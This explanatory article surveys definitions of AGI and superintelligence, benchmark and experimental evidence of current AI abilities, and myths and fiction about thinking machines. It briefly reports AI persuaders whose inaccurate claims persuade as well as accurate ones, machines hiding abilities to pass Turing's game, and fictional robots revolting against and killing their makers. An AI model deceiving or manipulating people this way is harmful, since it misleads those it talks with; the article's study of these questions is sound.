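# Human-like and superhuman AI, and why the public fears it

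## What do "human-level" and "superintelligent" mean?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a computer system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical human adult. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that far outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive domains. A program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at chess, but it is not a superintelligence because it can only play chess. Researchers disagree about whether any system has reached human level, but no superintelligence exists yet.

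The ideas of human-level and superintelligent AI date from the first decades of electronic computing, and were long found mainly in speculation and fiction. Many of the largest AI companies now aim to build human-level AI in the coming decade. Much of the public fears the consequences, such as lost jobs or machines that nobody can stop. Debates about this fear often stall over definitions, since two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is "human-level".

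An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit a body of data. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models with one another and sometimes with people.

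### From a party game to "AGI"

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) avoided defining intelligence by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. He thought the question hopeless as worded, because anyone who took the meaning of "think" from common usage would end up settling it by opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he gave the other part to a man, so that the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being. The messages are typed to keep looks and voices out of the contest, because Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities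 from physical ones.

Turing raised the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once because people are slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in a way that doesn't resemble human thought. He granted that the objection was very strong, and answered only that it doesn't matter for a machine that can play the game well. On his view, then, success in the game is good evidence of intelligence, but failure proves little. In one of his sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds, and replies 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Whether or not Turing planted the error, a machine has to hide the abilities in which it exceeds people to play the game well.

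Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would correctly identify the machine no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. This is a loose threshold for human-level AI because it depends on the interrogator's skill and patience, and it measures how human-like a machine seems in conversation rather than how much it can do.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would also be better at it than people. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent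 machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The definition does not establish how large each improvement would be, and an explosion requires improvements that do not dwindle.

Good also explained why he cared so little about the human level. In 1962, a speaker on British television had remarked that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He put the value of an ultraintelligent machine at a million times one published estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but added that the value might be negative, because the human race might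 become redundant. He wrote that people would fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them.

The name "artificial general intelligence" came three decades later. In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland was worried about how new technology would affect the balance of power between states. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence had implications far beyond anything in the Pentagon's plans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits him with the first use of the term and quotes his definition, which covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can serve wherever "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, independently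 coined the same term for the title of a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. That use of the term emphasized learning, in that an AGI should be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. The two meanings differ, since a machine could do most of the jobs people had in its day and still be poor at learning new ones.

The current meaning of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster; at a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds organised so that the whole outperforms any existing group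 or institution across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, roughly as human thought differs from that of other animals. Distinguishing these forms makes superintelligence easier to picture, because greater speed and numbers require no ability that humans lack.

### Where to draw the line

A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The definitions in use differ on these points.

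Some definitions are based on the economic work a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. OpenAI's founding charter has a similar definition. Such definitions are useful because wages and output are observable. But they leave out abilities that nobody pays for, and the stock of valuable work changes as machines take over some of it.

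Another version counts jobs instead of tasks, so a system qualifies once it can do most or all human jobs. This choice has a large effect on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues discuss a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though jobs are made up of tasks and the two forecasts should therefore be close. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment lagging behind capability. Wording probably accounts for some of it too, since they report that framing the same definition differently can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

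A third approach uses several levels instead of a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system's performance against adults who have the skill in question. An "Emerging" system matches or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as half of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least as well as 90% of them, and a "Virtuoso" system at least as well as 99%. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates breadth separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. It classifies the leading chatbots of 2023 as general but only "Emerging".

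The word "skilled" makes this standard higher than it may seem. For a violin piece, the comparison group is violinists, and the median violinist plays far better than the median adult. A system at the "Competent" level on most tasks would therefore outperform a typical person on most of them, and would be competent at a wider range of tasks than any individual.

François Chollet, a software engineer who designs AI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns tasks that are new to it, rather than how well it performs. On this view, a high score may show only that the developers had plenty of training data.

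### A worked example: how GPT-5 reached 57 per cent

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of psychological research and classifies mental abilities according to which test scores rise and fall together. The test covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 per cent. A system earns points on narrower tests within each ability, and the total is its "AGI score", with 100 per cent marking AGI.

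They applied the scheme to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth at most ten points.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
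| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
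| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The entries are scored in parts. Mathematics has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 earned four of these ten points, two for arithmetic and one each for algebra and probability, while GPT-5 earned all ten. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know or believe. It got two of the four points for induction and missed the single point for adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated rule from feedback on one's own attempts.

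Ten of the thirty points between the two models came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, and another thirteen came from mathematics and reasoning. The scores in three rows did not change. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Both also earned four of six points for fluent recall, but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models produce. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the 57 per cent reflects what was available in 2025.

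A single total hides most of this. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points (97 per cent) for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It earned only 7 of 30 (23 per cent) for the two long-term memory rows and speed, the same as GPT-4 had. Adding the scores also lets a high score in one ability offset a zero in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead, as one might for a machine that needs all its parts, gives both models zero.

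Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could reach 90 per cent while scoring zero for memory storage, and that it would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile, which they call "jagged" because it mixes superhuman, ordinary and poor performance. They also describe how developers work around the gaps. A model that cannot learn from yesterday's conversation can reread a transcript of it, if the transcript fits into the amount of text the model can take in at once. This is inefficient, and they say it fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. A user who sees only the workaround may well think that the model has the missing ability.

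The framework has other weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are one choice among many. The examples are in English. People grade the tasks by hand, so different graders may arrive at different scores. A score of 100 per cent stands for someone highly proficient in every tested ability, which is much more than most graduates could manage. The framework does make clear that it excludes physical skill and money. Press reports said that OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions.

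Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a different sense, to describe the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for the same pattern in AI models, using benchmarks as the tests. A single factor explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical human studies. On a four-benchmark set, the figure was 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024, and it fell to 64 per cent after specialised reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The later group contained only four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. Later models also tend to be better at everything, which inflates such correlations. Still, the study distinguishes two meanings of "general", the number of tasks a system can do and how strongly its abilities are correlated.

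Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, dispense with the total. They criticise earlier attempts for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people. Their own list has ten faculties:

- perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory and reasoning;
- metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition;
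- problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others at once.

Evaluators would give a system a broad set of private tasks for each of ten faculties. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, then calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample.

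So far this is more a plan than a measurement, because the published profiles describe three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests. They also accept that, because they test whole systems, including tools, a model counts as more intelligent when it has better software around it, even though the model itself has not changed.

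### Intelligence without a human yardstick

All these thresholds compare machines with people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that does not mention people at all:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbol $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. Each $\mu$ is an environment, a task that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity. The sum $\sum$ adds the weighted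 rewards over all environments to give $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose one environment needs 3 bits to describe and another needs 10, giving them weights of 1/8 and 1/1024. An agent that improves its reward in the simple one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.0125 to its score. Improving from 0 to 1 in the complex one adds less than 0.001. No single complicated task counts for much, so an agent scores well by succeeding across very many of them.

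Nobody can calculate the score, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment, but it is useful as a concept. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use it in *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, to describe intelligence as a continuum with a theoretical upper end. On this view, human level is one region of the continuum, and there is no special reason for progress to stop there. "All computable tasks" may not be the right scale, since most of them are of no interest to anyone. Genewein and colleagues note that one could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest, but would lose some of the mathematical guarantees.

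### Where superintelligence begins

Genewein and colleagues mark two widely separated points on that continuum. They define AGI as a system that performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, without addressing the difference between the median person and the median skilled person. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, since current systems already exceed people in many respects.

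Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for ASI than Good or Bostrom did. Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, while they require a system that beats large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. Even with only 10,000 experts, that means outdoing 100,000 person-years of work within one year. Systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

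The definition fixes the technology available to humans at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so a threshold relative to people would otherwise keep moving. Without a fixed date, humans could always match a superintelligence by building one and using it. Genewein and colleagues considered another test, under which a system counts as ASI once a large group of humans working with it does no better than the system alone. They set it aside, partly because it sets an even higher bar and partly because it could mislead people into thinking that humans would then be obsolete, when someone would still have to decide which results are worth having.

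Many systems could fall between the two points. A system at expert level in every field, but above it in none, would have a breadth that no human has, and Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Good would have disagreed, since such a system surpasses no expert in the expert's own field.

Outside the research literature, the two terms are often used interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the US Marine Corps University website, treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing and gives both a definition close to Bostrom's. The US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI since 29 September 2026, with no capability threshold. A reader who sees a forecast of "AGI within five years" may therefore picture a machine that outthinks whole research fields, when the forecaster meant something closer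 to a capable office worker.

### Is there such a thing as human level?

Some critics think there is no clear human standard to compare AI against. People differ in talent, schooling and culture, and they specialise; a surgeon and a translator have few professional skills in common. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because there is no agreed list of tasks, way of combining abilities, or allowance of time and tools. He argues that even an agreed baseline would not help, since human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. People fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine, for example. He concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

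A comparison can be conventional and still be exact. "Tall" has no fixed reference point, but "above the 90th percentile of height among Dutch women aged 30" does. Burnell and colleagues make the comparison exact for AI by specifying the population, tasks, conditions and percentile. Majumdar treats AGI as a property that a system has only relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of success, and a budget of computing power, time and tools. He considers a claim that some system is AGI undefined, rather than false, until these are specified and the claim can be tested.

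The reply succeeds, I think most readers would grant, at the price of some surprises about what the exact versions mean.

Requiring an AI system to reach the human median on all ten faculties sets a standard that most humans would fail, because people are stronger in some faculties than in others. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. Human abilities are correlated, however, and a moderate correlation of 0.5 between each pair would raise the share to about one in eleven. That correlation would give a common factor of about the strength that Krakauer cites for human tests. A threshold of "most cognitive tasks" is easier to meet and closer to what a typical person can do.

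Whether current AI counts as AGI can also depend on the definition. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychometrics or learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He selected the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so the results should be treated mainly as an illustration.

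Majumdar proves that even with a fully specified threshold, an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can, under some conditions, make a system lose its AGI status. The simplest case is a system close to the threshold. Suppose the standard is success on 90 per cent of tasks and a system achieves 90.5 per cent. If one task in every hundred is replaced, and the system passed the old tasks but fails the new ones, its success rate drops to 89.5 per cent and it no longer qualifies, although the system itself hasn't changed.

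## Which human abilities do today's AI systems have?

A small change in the mix of tasks can change the overall verdict on an AI system, so its abilities are easier to judge one at a time. In late 2026 the best models match or beat most people at typed conversation, persuasion, mathematics and some kinds of learning. The evidence is weaker for long, open-ended work and for lasting memory, and none of the tests below involves physical tasks.

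### Conversation

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran Turing's game with language models in five-minute conversations. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was picked in 23 per cent. Nearly 500 people took part, and models also passed in fifteen-minute conversations.

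If interrogators could not tell a model from a person, it would score 50 per cent, because they could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored higher because its messages matched the interrogators' idea of human writing more closely than real people's messages did. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both had detailed instructions to play a particular character. Without them, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa's to 38. Bergen concluded that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

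A later experiment weakens this conclusion for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received, and had it write its own instructions. They expected it to fail because they ran the game in Finnish, which is scarce in training data. In 36 games, 17 judges ended up right, 16 wrong and three undecided. The sample is small, so these figures would also fit judges who are right about two times in three. When judges relied on style, such as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong more often than right. Questions about memories, feelings and tastes worked somewhat better.

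Imitating a particular person to people who know them is harder. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that drew on ten years of one author's private messages. The judges were 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. They chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the alternative was a friend imitating the author, they chose the system in seven of ten rounds. Chance could explain either result. The rules also barred the judges from asking about something only the real author would know, which is the obvious way to detect an imitation.

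### Persuasion

Persuading someone is a different ability from holding a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The team came mainly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

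| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of this lead seems to come from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then used the same AI to coach the debaters, which narrowed the gap. It closed only when they limited the AI to the debaters' message length and pace, which cut the checkable factual claims in its conversations from 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The advantage resembles what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence,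 but in a single task.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on giving. The participants were also paid volunteers typing to strangers. The results support the view that AI can be a tireless and unusually effective campaigner, but they provide little evidence that it can talk anyone into anything.

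### Mathematics

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its newest public model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A score so close to the maximum cannot show how much further a model's ability goes, but unsolved problems can. The most famous of these was apparently solved in November 2026.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points on one particular line. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had developed with the company's model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new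 results* explains that a small core program tests every step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written this core in several languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

A computer can check a proof perfectly and still have checked a proof of the wrong theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, therefore covers four points:

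- experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis;
- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors;
- two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement;
- several independent checkers accepted the proof.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the result, so early reports that called the proof unverified are out of date, at least for the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version, but the communities' statement does not certify that proof.

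The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the proof still has no conventional written explanation, and that Alpöge himself called the code "full of garbage" but pointed out that it compiles. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

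The usual human baseline is missing here, but more than 160 years of failed attempts are a demanding substitute. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP he doubted that any human was about to find such a proof, though he had not yet seen a manuscript. By Alpöge's account, he steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The achievement is therefore a joint one, and nobody has shown that the model would have got there alone. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because a program such as Lean can check whether a proof is valid, while doctors and judges have no equivalent check on their decisions.

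### Learning an unfamiliar task, and remembering it

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan. The score depends on both finishing and using few moves. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who finished it. This is somewhat stricter than a typical person's performance, because it leaves out those who gave up.

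ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and a test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long histories.

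| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did far better in OpenAI's harness with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The gap therefore has more to do with what the model can carry over between moves than with how long it thinks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same finding with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

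The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, since it treats all companies' models alike. For comparing Astra with people, the provider's harness is arguably fairer, because the people in the study did not forget their own reasoning after every move. In that harness Astra, at maximum effort, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than machines, and acknowledges that Astra has passed human parity on this measure. It still holds that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness.

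Neither score is evidence of lasting memory, since a system can carry information through one game without using it to play better a month later. Hendrycks and colleagues found a gap in GPT-5's long-term storage, the kind of memory needed for that later improvement. The system in the personal imitation game got around this gap by searching an archive of messages whenever it needed a fact.

### Long independent work

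METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a "time horizon" to measure how well they work independently. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

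METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4 (2023) at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 (2025) at 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, or two working days, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR can only locate the point at which a model fails half the time if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Very long tasks are expensive to create because METR also has to know how long a skilled person takes to do them. The horizon is also a generous measure because it requires only a 50 per cent success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker.

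AI systems also handle long tasks with a clear finish better than open-ended ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 built and ran the experiments, doing all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. The study covered only two papers, and researchers may judge rivals to their own work harshly.

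### Physical action

All of these systems worked with text or on a screen. OpenAI advertises Astra as the best model in the world at using a computer, which means operating programs and websites. That covers much of what an office worker does with their hands, but not lifting, cooking or nursing. A high score on any of these tests is not evidence that a robot running the same model could clear a table. Modern researchers have mostly kept Turing's restriction to typed messages, though popular depictions of human-like machines usually go beyond it.

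### Does performing an ability require an inner life?

Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers. These ratings reflect how participants perceived the conversation. When a canvasser sympathises with someone, listeners can usually assume some feeling behind the words, because people learn to talk about feelings largely by having them. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing about feelings, so it could produce the same sentences with or without feeling anything.

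The Turing test experiments illustrate the difference. GPT-4.5 could pass for a person when it was given a character to play, but mostly failed when it was not. A character's childhood memories can be convincing even though no one lived them. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. A later model may well manage that, but this would not show whether it is ever afraid. The tests also don't prove that models feel nothing, because they measure behaviour, which is all that most definitions of human-level AI require.

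### Which definitions does the evidence meet?

Current systems meet Turing's threshold that interrogators correctly tell the machine from the human at most 70 per cent of the time. Interrogators testing GPT-4.5 were right only 27 per cent of the time.

If human-level AI means doing most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical adult, the case that it already exists is strong but incomplete. The best models reach or exceed that level in conversation, persuasion, mathematics and learning new games. But these results come from different models in different tests, and nobody has yet tested one system and a representative sample of adults on the full range of tasks that Burnell and colleagues propose.

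No system has been shown to meet the stricter definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require proficiency in every ability, including long-term memory storage, which the newer results do not demonstrate. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says it is "not claiming" that Astra qualifies, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. To do most or all human jobs, a system would need a body for many of them and, for others, the kind of judgement that the research agents lacked.

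Superintelligence is a further claim because it concerns the range of a system's abilities as well as their level. In late November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", the news site Common Dreams reported. He was largely describing forthcoming models, which he said could automate AI research and improve themselves. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there is no risk of superintelligence coming at all. The Riemann proof is the best evidence for Wang's view, since it settled a question that had defeated generations of specialists. But Genewein and colleagues would require a system to outdo large groups of experts in virtually every field. The proof solved one problem, in the field where machines can most easily check their own work, and a mathematician chose the direction.

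## How have myths, novels and films pictured thinking machines?

Storytellers imagined thinking machines nearly three thousand years before anyone could build one. In a typical plot, people make a machine to serve them, and it fails them because of a human quality it has or lacks. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, trace this to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". Dihal adds in a lecture that a machine able to fulfil that wish would need enough autonomy to refuse.

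### From golden servants to evolving machines

The thinking machines in the earliest stories gave their makers no trouble. In Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BC, the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens with understanding, speech and strength to help in his forge. In a later Greek epic, the bronze giant Talos guards Crete by throwing boulders at invaders. The stories told in medieval Europe were darker. Scholars such as Roger Bacon were rumoured to have bronze heads that could answer any question, and in these tales somebody usually destroys the head.

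In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with sacred words. It has a human body and follows orders, but it usually cannot speak. In a version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem does the housework and grows every day. The Hebrew word *emet* ("truth") is written on its forehead, and erasing the first letter leaves *met* ("dead"). One owner's golem never disobeys him, but he waits too long to stop it, and it grows until he can no longer reach its forehead. He tells it to take off his boots and erases the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls on him and kills him.

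Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about a biological creature rather than a machine, but it became the model for later robot stories. Victor Frankenstein makes a creature that has feelings, then runs away from it as soon as it wakes. It learns to speak by secretly listening to a family, and people attack it for its looks. It asks Victor for a mate, and he starts to make one but destroys her. The creature has already killed his young brother, and now it kills his best friend and his bride. Its grievance is neglect, so the novel can be read as a warning against abandoning such a being as much as against creating one.

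Samuel Butler, an English author farming sheep in New Zealand, imagined machines with no feelings. He published "Darwin among the Machines" as a letter to a newspaper in 1863, and Taylor and Dorin, in their history of self-reproducing machines, discuss it among the earliest writing on machines that evolve. Butler treated watches as descendants of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, as Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* recounts. In his account, people keep improving machines and come to depend on them, until humans are to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler called for the destruction of every machine, and the citizens in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) destroy those invented in the previous 300 years.

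### Robots and computers

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are workers made of artificial flesh. The company that makes them leaves out feelings to keep them cheap. A visitor pities the robots and persuades a company scientist to make some more like people. These robots resent serving humans, whom they consider less capable, and lead a revolt that leaves only one man alive.

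The American writer Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which artificial beings turn on their makers, and he called the fear that they will the "Frankenstein complex". He gave his own robots three laws. A robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey orders, unless doing so would break the first law. It must protect itself, unless doing so would break either of the first two. Because these laws rule out rebellion, the trouble in his stories has to come from something else.

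In Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The robot was expensive, so its makers gave it an unusually strong drive to protect itself. At a certain distance from the pool, this drive balances the order, which is weak because it was given casually, and the robot runs in circles while the men's protection against the heat fails. One of them finally walks into danger to get the robot's help, because Asimov's laws of robotics put human life above both orders and the robot's own safety. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls the laws "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

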